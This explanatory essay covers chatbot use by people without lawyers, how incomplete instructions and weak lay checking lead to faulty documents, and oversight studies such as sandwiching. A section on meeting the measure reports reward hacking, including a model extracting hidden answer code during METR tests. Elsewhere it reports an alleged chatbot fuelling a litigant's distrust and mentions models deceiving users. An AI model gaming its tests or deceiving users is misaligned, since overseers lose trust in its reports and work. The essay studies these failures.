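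The first explanation fits poorly with the figures for plaintiffs and defendants. People who fall behind on a credit card get sued, so they would appear as defendants, but the number of self-represented defendants fell. Debt could still have left more plaintiffs unable to pay a lawyer. The second explanation cannot account for all of the rise, because the share had already grown by three percentage points in fiscal 2024, which ended before the new administration took office. It may well have contributed to the jump in 2025.

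The response makes a better point about the two groups of cases. Patent holders are more likely to be rich than people facing foreclosure, so a rise concentrated in cases like foreclosure could reflect hardship as well as easier drafting. According to the response, the paper's data also show that the self-represented share rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, a period Shah and Levy describe as stable. If that is right, a recession can raise the share by several points without any chatbots. AI probably explains a good part of the recent increase, but the filing counts cannot establish how much.

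### How much of the text AI wrote

To look for AI more directly, Shah and Levy drew 200 complaints at random from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The flagged share was 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in the first months of 2026. Because the sample was only 200 complaints a year, the true figure for 2026 could plausibly be from 13% to 24%.

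The Georgetown response wrongly describes all 1,600 complaints as filed by people without lawyers. The sample also includes lawyers' complaints, and probably over-represents them, because the documents came from a public archive whose main contributors are lawyers, journalists and researchers. If people without lawyers use AI more, the share of all complaints that involve AI is higher than 18%.

The response also objects that nobody had tested Pangram on legal text. On false alarms, the 800 older complaints largely answer this objection, because they were written before ChatGPT or in its first weeks and the program flagged only one. But lawyers probably wrote most of them. Litigants without a lawyer may be more likely to write in a second language, and the response cites research in which detectors wrongly flagged such writers. The older complaints also do not show how much AI text the program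 misses. In one study the response cites, paraphrasing reduced a detector's success from 70.3% to 4.6%. And a flag does not show whether a chatbot invented a complaint or tidied up the plaintiff's own account.

State courts handle most American lawsuits, and a Stanford University team studied filings in two of these courts. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection cases, that people filed in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties in 2026 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. The researchers found that ordinary detectors struggle with legal vocabulary and standard phrases, so they calibrated theirs for legal writing. Their figure is about twice Shah and Levy's, but the courts, mix of cases and methods all differ, so comparing the two does not show how fast AI use is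 growing.

### Three kinds of faulty filing

In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with an £89 million claim against Qatar National Bank in which the claimants had cited 45 cases. LawCareers.Net reports in *High Court warns lawyers over AI misuse after fake case-law citations* (2025) that 18 of them did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research by his own client, which the judge, Dame Victoria Sharp, called extraordinary. This reversed the usual roles, since the lawyer was receiving research from a lay person. The cause was verification failure, because the solicitor was competent to judge the research and could have looked up all 45 cases in an hour and a half, at two minutes each.

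Lay people have filed documents with the same kind of fault. In a discrimination claim against Ryanair, a member of cabin crew asked for €170,000 and cited nine earlier cases. The Irish Times' *Labour Court issues guidance on use of AI in preparing cases* (2026) reports that none of the nine was accurate. One case never happened. He cited another as an award of compensation, but the claim had failed. He at first denied using AI and later admitted it.

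He needed no legal training to find these faults. A search would have shown that a case was missing, and anyone can read the end of a decision to see who won. So the cause is again verification failure, provided he could read the decisions for free and knew that chatbots invent cases. If he did not know this, he was in the position of the client in *Ross v Caunters*, whom nobody had told about the rule on witnesses, and the cause is closer to incapacity. Not knowing becomes a weaker excuse as courts publish more warnings.

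Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move* counts 295 Australian cases in which a court or tribunal identified a problem with someone's use of AI. The researchers who wrote it maintain a database of such cases. Self-represented people were responsible for 81% of the 295. The count includes only problems that courts noticed and mentioned, and the pattern is not the same everywhere. James Boasberg, the chief federal trial judge in Washington, DC, told Law360 that the only invented cases he had seen came from lawyers.

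Law360 also reports an example from Judge Wilson of a Washington state court. She received a document, which she believes a chatbot wrote, that cited and described the law accurately. None of that law was relevant to the case, and she had to explain this to the person who filed it. The litigant could have checked every citation and summary against the original sources and found nothing wrong, but deciding whether a rule applies to a set of facts requires a lawyer. The cause is incapacity, unless the litigant gave the chatbot the wrong facts, which would make it a specification failure.

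Other lawyers and judges describe similar faults. Simpson reports in *Barrister warns of risks as litigants-in-person turn to ChatGPT* that the barrister William Rees-Mogg faced an opponent whose ChatGPT argument cited real cases but contained mistakes "immediately obvious to any lawyer" and "hard to spot for someone without training". Wendy Beetlestone, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, told Law360 that when defendants ask her to dismiss a claim, self-represented plaintiffs often send AI-written replies that explain why she should dismiss it. The plaintiffs file these replies because they cannot tell a good argument from a bad one.

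Invented citations get most of the attention, and they are the easiest of these faults to prevent. If chatbots stop inventing cases, or a program looks up each case they cite, most of the remaining faults will be the kind Judge Wilson saw.

### Access, burden and false confidence

A person who cannot pay a lawyer may have no help other than a chatbot. Jennifer Gundlach, a law professor at Hofstra University, told Law360 that AI can help people set out their facts clearly and identify claims they did not know they had, and that a typed complaint is easier to read than a handwritten form. Boasberg finds such filings somewhat more coherent than they used to be, but also longer. Two of England's most senior judges have praised AI for helping people without lawyers formulate their claims, according to the Law Society Gazette.

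Much of the burden falls on other people. Judge Wilson used to see one or two motions from a self-represented litigant, and now, she says, "they can file 10 motions in 20 minutes". Judges and opponents have to read them all. In the federal court for New Jersey, self-represented filings rose by more than 80% between 2024 and the first 11 months of 2026, while the number of judges and staff stayed the same. IBTimes UK's *Britain's Employment Tribunal Backlog Hits 64,000 Cases as AI Drafted Claims Rise* describes a health service employee whose chatbot wrote a 282-page claim with 67 allegations. He told the judge that he meant to rely on about a tenth of them but could not say which. Delays also hurt people with good cases, many of whom have no lawyer either.

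False confidence can also hurt the litigants themselves. Ben Doherty, an employment lawyer, says in Lindsays' *How AI Is Creating Unrealistic Expectations In Employment Disputes* that people can keep asking a chatbot until it gives the answer they want. He says some have turned down sensible settlement offers and then lost at the tribunal. Product Law Perspective's *AI-Assisted Pro Se Litigation* (2026) summarises a more extreme allegation, made by the insurer Nippon Life in its lawsuit against OpenAI. Nippon alleges that a woman who had settled her case asked ChatGPT about her lawyer's advice, and that ChatGPT supported her distrust of him and then helped her produce more than 60 filings in an attempt to reopen the case. Nippon says it spent nearly $300,000 defending itself. No court has yet accepted Nippon's claims, and Doherty's firm sells the advice that people are going without. But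 anyone who has only a chatbot's opinion of her case will find it hard to know when to stop, and the harm in both accounts could have happened without an obvious mistake by the chatbot.

The Georgetown response is sceptical in a different way. It defends people who use AI to reach a court, but its author has argued elsewhere that there is little evidence that legal technology helps people at all. Test results suggest that the models know a great deal of law. Shah and Levy cite research in which GPT-4, released in 2023, passed a simulated American bar exam and, on a set of legal reasoning tests, scored 83% for spotting the issue and 90% for stating what follows from a rule. Current models are much stronger, but their exam results may rise a long way before the results of self-represented litigants do. An exam question contains all the facts that matter and a marker knows the answer, while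 a litigant has to decide which facts to mention and then judge the reply herself. Self-represented people still almost never win, which supports the sceptical view so far. But the figures only cover cases filed up to the middle of 2025, which is too early to show what the models of 2026 can do for them.

### What courts ask lay people to check

Courts have mostly responded by allowing AI and making the person who files a document responsible for it. In Ireland, the Labour Court tells parties that they must answer for the reliability of anything they present. The Court of Appeal in London heard from a mother who had represented herself in a family case and cited some authorities that did not exist and others that were irrelevant. The court accepted that she had not meant to mislead anyone. The Law Society of Ireland's *London court absolves mother after AI use* reports that one judge found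 it "entirely understandable" that people in her position use AI, but added that parties without lawyers also owe a duty to the court, as represented parties do.

The Employment Appeal Tribunal went into more detail in *Hancox v Sutherland* (2026). Two days before a hearing, Mr Hancox sent the tribunal a written argument of about 300 pages and 132,000 words, produced with ChatGPT. The tribunal's limit is 20 pages. Reading his argument at 250 words a minute would take nearly nine hours. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *EAT Guidance On The Use Of AI By Unrepresented Parties* (2026), he wrote that he did not expect the judge to read every page, and he gave his opponents until 4pm the next day to point out any errors. At the hearing he accepted that much of the document lacked credibility.

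The tribunal ignored the argument and held that a party may not leave the checking to the other side. It required anyone who prepares a document with AI to follow the procedural rules, check the document's accuracy as thoroughly as they reasonably can, and include only relevant points, focusing on the best ones.

The accuracy requirement roughly matches the distinction between verification failure and incapacity, because it covers only faults that people could find with reasonable care. The relevance requirement has no such limit. A lay person can count pages and look up citations, but Judge Wilson's litigant could not have met the demand for relevance by trying harder. Mr Hancox's case shows how much can depend on relevance. Thomson Snell & Passmore's *AI-Generated Pleadings And Submissions* (2026) notes that the tribunal let one ground of appeal go forward, on whether he had received fair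 notice and a fair chance to respond before an earlier tribunal struck out part of his claim. He had at least one point worth arguing, and he could have made it in a short document.

Judge Wilson would prefer two or three pages in which people say who they are, what they want and why she should give it to them. She says that if she has the facts and the request, she can usually work out whether a legal theory supports it. An employment judge who had received 47 pages of apparently AI-written documents likewise asked the party for a single document in their own words. Litigants can check such a document because they know what happened to them and what they want, and they can leave the judge to decide which law applies. This approach works less well for a will, because no judge will read it until after the client has died.

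## Writing instructions when you do not know what to ask for

A chatbot often drafts from whatever the client has typed, so a fact she leaves out may never come up. A judge who receives two plain pages from a litigant, by contrast, can ask for a missing date. Longer instructions help only up to a point, because nobody can cover everything and a lay client has particular trouble telling which facts matter.

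### Why instructions are always incomplete

Economists call an agreement "complete" if it fixes what the agent receives for every action in every possible circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why people routinely fail to write one. They cannot foresee every circumstance, and drafting terms for the ones they do foresee takes time and money. Some conditions are useless in a contract because a court could not verify them. People also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither side means it to require payment for rotten peas or delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

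The contract for peas still works because courts and custom supply the missing terms. Similarly, a worker paid only for carrying boxes across a room will walk round a vase in her path because she expects trouble if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that AI systems will need some way to use outside norms to fill the gaps.

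Today's chatbots learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and they fill many gaps in instructions sensibly. A client who has never heard of executors will probably still get a clause in her will appointing one. But knowing how wills usually work lets a chatbot add only what nearly everyone would want. It cannot infer that this client has a cottage in Ireland.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They chose three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products), drew up 20 plausible requirements for each, and wrote prompts that stated only ten of them. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. For requirements about format, the figure was 70.7%. For requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning travellers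 about the weather, it was 22.9%. Legal requirements are often conditional too. For example, what a will should say about a house depends on who else owns it. Models may therefore be worst at supplying the requirements that a lay client most needs them to supply.

She cannot solve this by listing every requirement, because she can't list the ones she has never heard of. Models can also follow requirements less reliably as the list grows. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy fell by up to 19%, though newer models probably cope better with long lists.

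### What lay people leave out

*Tighten, Cull and Focus* (2022) reports a laboratory experiment in New Zealand in which Bridgette Toy-Cronin and her colleagues had lay people and lawyers explain the same legal problem through a mock online court. According to a University of Otago recruitment notice (2019), the plan was for participants to interview a mock client and then file a claim in a portal based on a working Canadian one. Retired judges assessed some of the claims without knowing who had written them.

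The lay claims were worse overall, though some were very good and some of the lawyers' claims were poor. Lay people reported fewer of the legally important details, and when they did report one, they sometimes gave it no clear purpose or confused the reader. Some lawyers made the opposite mistake and wrote claims so complicated that they would not have been worth the cost of pursuing.

In a smaller study, *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured such omissions. They asked eight law students and eight other undergraduates to read about real Chinese civil cases for two minutes each, then describe each case from memory to a legal assistant, as if they were the claimant. Both groups wrote about the same amount, but the law students included 86.6% of the details that experts had marked as central to the dispute, while the others included 68.1% and so left out more than twice as many.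 The sample was very small, and a real claimant would remember her own case better, though she wouldn't have been given a tidy statement of the facts first.

Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that the standard tests of legal AI hide this problem. They define legal reasoning as applying the law to a well-formed question, and lawyering as the earlier work of extracting the relevant facts from a client's account and putting them in a usable order. Experts have already done the lawyering for test sets such as LegalBench and LEXam, so the scores give an upper bound on how well a model does. People without lawyers depend on the lower bound, which these tests do not measure.

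To illustrate the difference, Lou and Shin took 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, which draws on law school exams, and gave them to three small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini). They then spoiled the questions in different ways:

- They put a typing error into every fourth, third or second word.
- They placed 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before the question and the same number after it.
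- They scattered the scenery through the question, with two sentences of it between each sentence and each answer choice.

Accuracy generally fell, and the models' ranking changed. The sample was small, so Lou and Shin draw no firm conclusions, and some of the ranking changes could be due to chance. A typing error in every second word is also worse than most people's typing. More importantly, the experiment tested only poor presentation. Each spoiled question still contained every fact needed to answer it, whereas the client with the Irish cottage has left one out.

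For omissions, Lou and Shin rely on other people's research, and they misread one result. Yang and colleagues found that models reliably met a requirement nobody had stated in 41.1% of cases. Lou and Shin cite this success rate as how often models silently fill in missing facts and carry on. Their other main source, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), supports them better. It tested 20 models on questions that included some with missing information, false premises or unknown answers. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer, and extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average. Lou and Shin infer that the training that raises scores on legal tests may also make models riskier for people who leave facts out.

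More recent evidence supports this. *LexPilot* tested three advanced models on legal questions that lacked essential facts. Only 4.2% to 7.3% of the models' replies told the user that something was missing, while 34.4% to 41.3% simply predicted the outcome of the case.

### Making the agent ask first

The client can end her request with "Before you draft anything, ask me what a solicitor would need to know, one question at a time." This instruction is useful because agents differ widely in how often they ask unprompted. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on office tasks with missing information, with 100 sessions per model and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never.

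Telling a model to ask questions does not guarantee good ones. The main experiment in *LexPilot* turned each of 432 Chinese court judgments into two consultations, one with all the key facts and one with some missing. The prompt told models to ask for any crucial details that were missing. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored only 0.72 out of 1 for telling the two kinds of consultation apart. When required to ask a question, it asked at least one that was relevant and answerable in 74% of cases. Asking generally improved the models' predictions of what the court had decided, but on average the predictions remained about 24% less accurate than with complete facts. Another AI system played the client, so the experiment did not test how real clients would respond.

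Questions can also fail because they are badly asked. According to *LHAW* (2026), the most common fault was asking several things at once. GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked too little in 31%. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies software tasks, treats whether the user can answer as a separate problem. For example, a client who has never heard of joint tenancies can say whether her husband's name is on the deeds, but not whether she is a joint tenant.

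A chatbot's questions might repair a lay request. Suppose a woman in England types, "Write me a tenancy agreement for my spare room, £600 a month, 12 months," and adds the sentence telling the chatbot to ask first. In answer to its questions, she says that she lives in the house herself, will share the kitchen and bathroom with the other person, and has a mortgage. Finally, it asks what she would want to happen if the two of them did not get on, and she says she would want the person to leave within a month.

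Her last answer contradicts the "12 months" in her request, and the first two suggest that she asked for the wrong document. In England, someone who shares the landlord's home is usually a lodger, with much less protection than a tenant. A corrected request might read: "Write a lodger agreement for one room in the house I live in. We will share the kitchen and bathroom. The rent is £600 a month, and either of us can end the agreement with a month's notice. Tell me what to check with my mortgage lender first." She could answer every question without knowing any law, because they were all about her house and what she wanted.

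Questions may have a drawback, however. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Half got a recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, and their answers shaped the recommendation. Each person saw one correct recommendation and two that broke a requirement stated in the brief. The brief stayed on the screen throughout.

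| Measure | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty answers in which the person named the fault | 38% | 30% |

The last difference could be due to chance, but the others were statistically significant. People who had answered questions accepted more answers, both correct and faulty. They distinguished between the two about as well as people who had not answered questions, with a gap in acceptance rates of 24 percentage points against 22. They seem to have trusted the answer in front of them more, although they reported no more trust in the assistant in general.

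Questions reduce specification failures but may increase verification failures. In the invented example of 1,000 documents, halving the number of inadequate instructions reduced the faulty documents from 150.4 to 103.2. If questions did this but also made clients catch errors less often, in the same proportion as 30% to 38%, the total would be about 108, and the client would still be much better off than without the questions.

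A person who has answered questions about what she wants should be especially careful when checking the parts of the draft that deal with those questions. In the smart lock case, she might say she wants to install the lock herself, and the draft might respect that but propose a two-week delivery when the brief required installation within a week. People accepted 60% of faulty drafts when the fault was in a part they had answered a question about, and 43% when it was elsewhere.

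### Making the agent state its assumptions

An agent can instead draft at once and list its assumptions. "I have assumed that you are the only owner of the house" would have exposed the joint tenancy, because the client would have known it was false. This is quicker than an interview, but the agent has to notice that it is making the assumption.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied agents that search for sources and write long reports. They first looked at how three junior researchers revised their questions after reading an answer. In 176 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first, often the scope of the question, such as a period or place (45%), or the correct technical term (37%). Wen and colleagues then removed such details from existing test questions and gave both versions to three agents.

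The reports met the questioner's needs less well, but their citations were about as accurate as before. A reader could therefore check every source and find nothing wrong with a report that answered a different question. The agents mostly showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on without asking.

In three of four comparisons, reports that stated an assumption had lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large, which would mean that the reports with assumptions were harder to write. Nobody read the assumptions and corrected the wrong ones, so the comparisons also leave out the main benefit of stating them. A client could make corrections easier by asking for each assumption as a separate sentence that she can mark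 true or false.

### Describing outcomes and test cases

Most clients cannot choose the wording of a will, but they can say what should happen. A client can describe the result, as in "I want my daughter to own the house after I die, even if my husband is still alive," instead of requesting a clause, as in "Leave my house to my daughter."

A test case describes a possible future and the result the client wants. She might write that if she dies first, her daughter gets the house; if her daughter dies first, the grandchildren get it; and if she sells the house, her daughter gets the money. She then asks what would happen under the draft in each case, preferably without revealing the answer she wants. Writing the first case may also prompt her to mention that her husband owns half the house.

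Programmers already do this with a suite of tests, each of which runs the program and compares the result with the expected one. A computer can't run a will, so someone has to work out its legal effect. A chatbot that got the law wrong in the draft may make the same mistake in the test, and a second chatbot may share the error.

The evidence for using test cases in legal documents is only indirect. Yang and colleagues found that models were good at guessing unstated preferences about format but poor at guessing conditional requirements, which test cases describe. Wen and colleagues found that removing the scope or technical terms usually did more damage than removing preferences about the answer. Both results suggest that a client should focus on describing her circumstances and what should happen if they change, and leave tone and layout to the chatbot.

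### Using a rubric written by an expert

Test cases cover only the futures a client can imagine. An expert can cover the rest with a rubric, a list of specific points the work must satisfy. A rubric for a will might include the item "Before drafting a gift of land, find out who else owns it and in what form." An expert writes the rubric once for many clients, as with the questions in a form tool.

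Researchers have mostly used such rubrics for scoring. *PLawBench* (2026) averages 8.7 items per case and gives most weight to facts that decide the nature of the case. It deducts points if a model keeps asking how the client feels and never asks about the contract or the payments.

For *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 25 legal experts worked through 461 cases from Chinese and US courts and wrote 3,411 items describing what a lawyer should ask or verify, about seven per case. Each of 26 models then interviewed a simulated client for up to ten turns and wrote a legal memo. The best model, GPT-5.5, satisfied 57.6% of the experts' items. GLM-5.1 satisfied only 36%, although its memos covered 76.6% of the relevant facts. A memo can therefore cover most of the facts even when the interview left out important follow-up questions. Models did worse with clients who deferred to the lawyer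 or said little, and a nervous first-time client may well do both.

These models did not have the rubric when they interviewed the client. The scores therefore show that models miss many questions experts would ask, but not how much a model improves when it has the rubric. An advice charity could test this by giving the rubric to its chatbot for half of its clients. The finding that models follow long lists less reliably is a reason to keep the rubric short, and seven or eight items per case seems manageable.

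### Meeting the measure without doing the task

A rubric is also an incomplete contract. If a developer trains a chatbot to score well on the item about land, it may learn to ask who owns the house and then ignore the answer. This would be reward hacking, scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recall an OpenAI system that learned to earn points in a boat-racing game by circling through targets, without ever finishing the race. This was a specification failure, because even a perfect checker would have passed the system's performance if they had only the scoring rule to judge it by.

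Reward hacking can make it hard to tell what a system can do. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On its standard setup, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

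When METR counted these attempts as failures, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was more than 270 hours, about 24 times the first estimate. METR does not consider any of these estimates a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

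The same runs gave such different results because the tests contained two specifications. Cheating counts as success if the scoring program alone defines the task, but as failure if the written rules and the purpose of the task also apply. Where the written rules forbade a strategy, the instructions were adequate and the scoring program failed to enforce them, so this is partly a verification failure. Better wording may still help, since METR believes prompts and the exact phrasing of tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

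Economists have studied a similar problem with human agents. Teachers who are paid by their pupils' test results may neglect teaching creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work showing that a fixed salary can be better, because a strong reward for the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the rest. For the same reason, scoring a chatbot heavily on the rubric items that are easiest to mark may be a mistake.

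### When the instruction is a theorem

In mathematics and some kinds of programming, a person can state exactly what she wants in a formal language. She can then use a proof assistant, such as Lean, to check every step of a proof that the work satisfies the statement. But the check does not show that the statement means what she intended.

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers. She asks an agent for a program and a proof that, for every list, its output is in ascending order. The agent writes a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so the proof is valid. The request should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Only a program that really sorts the list can meet both requirements.

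The definitions can mislead as well. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0. A person can therefore obtain a valid proof that some natural number x satisfies x − 1 = x, which is impossible in ordinary arithmetic. Someone who assumed the minus sign had its usual meaning would misunderstand what the proof established, much as a client can misunderstand "my children".

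Test cases help here too. Before asking for a proof, she can try the statement on the list 3, 1, 2 and check which outputs it allows. The first version would allow an empty list. If she were sorting people by age, even the corrected version would leave open which of two 40-year-olds comes first, and she would have to decide whether that matters.

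## What checkers without expertise catch and miss

Few people can state what they want as a theorem, so for most work the principal has to read the result and decide whether to believe it. Researchers measure how well people do this by using questions with a known right answer, called the ground truth, which they withhold until the checkers have decided.

### The sandwiching design

In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than most people but worse than experts, so that its ability lies between the two. People without expertise then try to get reliable work out of the model. They are allowed to question or even retrain it, but not to consult experts or anything experts have written. Experts assess the result only at the end. For example, lay people might work with a chatbot until they trusted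 the wills it drafted, and probate solicitors would then mark the drafts.

If the lay people's method fails, the researchers can revise it and try again. They hope to find a method that works the first time without an expert to mark the results, because there may be nobody who can mark them once a model is better than the experts.

Bowman and colleagues ran the first test of this design in 2022, in a simplified form. Participants could talk to a chatbot but not retrain it, and multiple-choice questions with known answers replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions on specialised subjects from the MMLU collection. The other answered questions from the QuALITY collection about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the whole story. Each person answered 100 questions with the chatbot's help and another 100 without it.

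| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Stories (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with chatbot, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the chatbot did about ten points better than the chatbot alone, and their notes describe how. On the stories, they asked for a quotation that contained the answer, or searched the text for an unusual term the chatbot had mentioned, such as "radium gun". On the exam questions, some asked the chatbot separately whether each possible answer was true or false, clearing the conversation between questions so that any inconsistency would show.

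The experiment had only ten participants. Bowman and colleagues also left out the best person in each group, who had scored 84% or 89% without help and so did not fit the design. They revealed the right answer after each question, which nobody can do for a real client, although accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. The participants' confidence was a poor guide to the remaining errors. The combined vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the exam questions, but about 16 of those answers were wrong.

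### When a person adds accuracy

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts and found that questioning the chatbot may have mattered less than it seemed. On the exam questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with the wrong one. Accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest.

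The message counts do not prove this, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. But the strategy could have produced most of the gain by itself. Suppose a person feels sure of her answer to a share k of the questions and is right on a share c of those. She accepts the model's answer to all the others, and the model is right on a share m of every kind of question. Her accuracy with the model is

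k × c + (1 − k) × m

which is better than the model's own accuracy by k × (c − m). If she feels sure of 40% of the questions, is right on 90% of those, and the model is right 60% of the time, together they score 72%. That is 12 points better than the model alone, although she has not caught a single error in the answers she accepted.

When the model scores 90%, the checker adds nothing. When it scores 95%, she lowers the result to 93% by overruling it on questions it answers better than she does. So deferring to a model looks like oversight only while the person knows things the model does not. On questions she cannot judge, she would accept a wrong answer as readily as a right one, however good the model was.

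The results on the stories are better evidence of real checking. Participants knew nothing about a story beforehand, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on the stories. The most likely explanation for the gain is that the chatbot could find the relevant passage and the person could confirm what it said.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reports a similar pattern across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compares people working with an AI system against whichever did better alone, the people or the system. It measures the difference with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. Across all the experiments g was −0.23, so on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Working with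 AI improved on people's own results where people were better than the AI (+0.46), but the combination did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (−0.54).

One set of experiments shows both effects with the same interface. An AI system could tell fake hotel reviews from real ones 73% of the time, people managed 55%, and together they scored 69%. On photographs of birds, the AI system also scored 73%, but people scored 81% and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

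A lay client with a legal draft probably resembles the people judging hotel reviews. She may still be better off with the chatbot than without it, because people with AI did much better than people alone (+0.64). Her checking can also be useful even if it lowers the average score, for example if she spoils two minor clauses but stops the will from disinheriting her daughter. The studies are also fairly old, and Recchia and colleagues point out that those from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

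Explanations from the AI system made no significant difference in the meta-analysis. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) suggest a possible reason in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same 74 papers. Only ten of the papers included experiments that told people the right answer after each case. Where people saw explanations but never learned the right answer, the person and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). Where people got both explanations and the right answer, the pair tended to do better (+0.30), although the uncertainty range includes zero. No experiment varied the feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the difference may have another cause. If Berger and colleagues are right, wills are a bad case, because a chatbot will explain every clause but the client will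 never find out whether it was right.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that lay people could hardly answer from their own knowledge. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, and each had two possible answers.

In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after talking to GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked to it scored 69%, significantly worse. Others first read arguments the model had written for each of the two answers, a very short form of debate, and scored 73%. Recchia and colleagues report in a longer 2025 version of the paper that participants scored 55% before talking to the model, barely better than guessing.

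The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was wrong on exactly one question per person, or 192 in all. Participants still got 72 of these right. In 20 of the 72, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, about a fifth of the 192, people drew contradictions out of the model or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. People who had read arguments for both sides did better on the questions the model got wrong than people who had not, although their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

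This method may stop working as models improve. Recchia and colleagues note that a model could be wrong without contradicting itself, either because it was competently deceiving the user or because its mistakes were consistent with one another.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers in the UK worked through 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first estimate of which answer was right, read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. The researchers told them that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

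People with the guiding questions scored 73% and those without them scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. At 20 minutes a question, each person did about 16 hours of research. They would have done at least as well by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave.

When GPT-4's answer was wrong, research made people in both groups more confident in it, when it should have made them less confident. They moved less towards GPT-4's wrong answers than towards its right ones, so they noticed something, but seldom enough to change their minds. Many took the absence of contrary evidence as support. One participant, unable to settle a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

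The guiding questions were not much help either. Experts judged that only 39% of the ones for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Among the first 67 participants, those with the guiding questions did slightly worse than those without them. Among the other 39, who received $15 for most of their correct answers, there was no significant difference, and confidence in wrong answers still rose.

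A separate group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was too small to establish much, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. But the results suggest that a client should do her own research before reading the chatbot's answer.

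If her research is right 73% of the time, the chatbot is right 75% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on about 62% of two-choice questions and be right on 89% of those. She could take the questions they disagree on to an expert. Their errors are probably related, because some questions are hard for everyone, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than these figures suggest. It would be weaker still if she had read the chatbot's answer first, since her research would no longer be independent of it. Some of Bowman and colleagues' participants noticed this problem and asked the chatbot for individual facts before asking for its answer.

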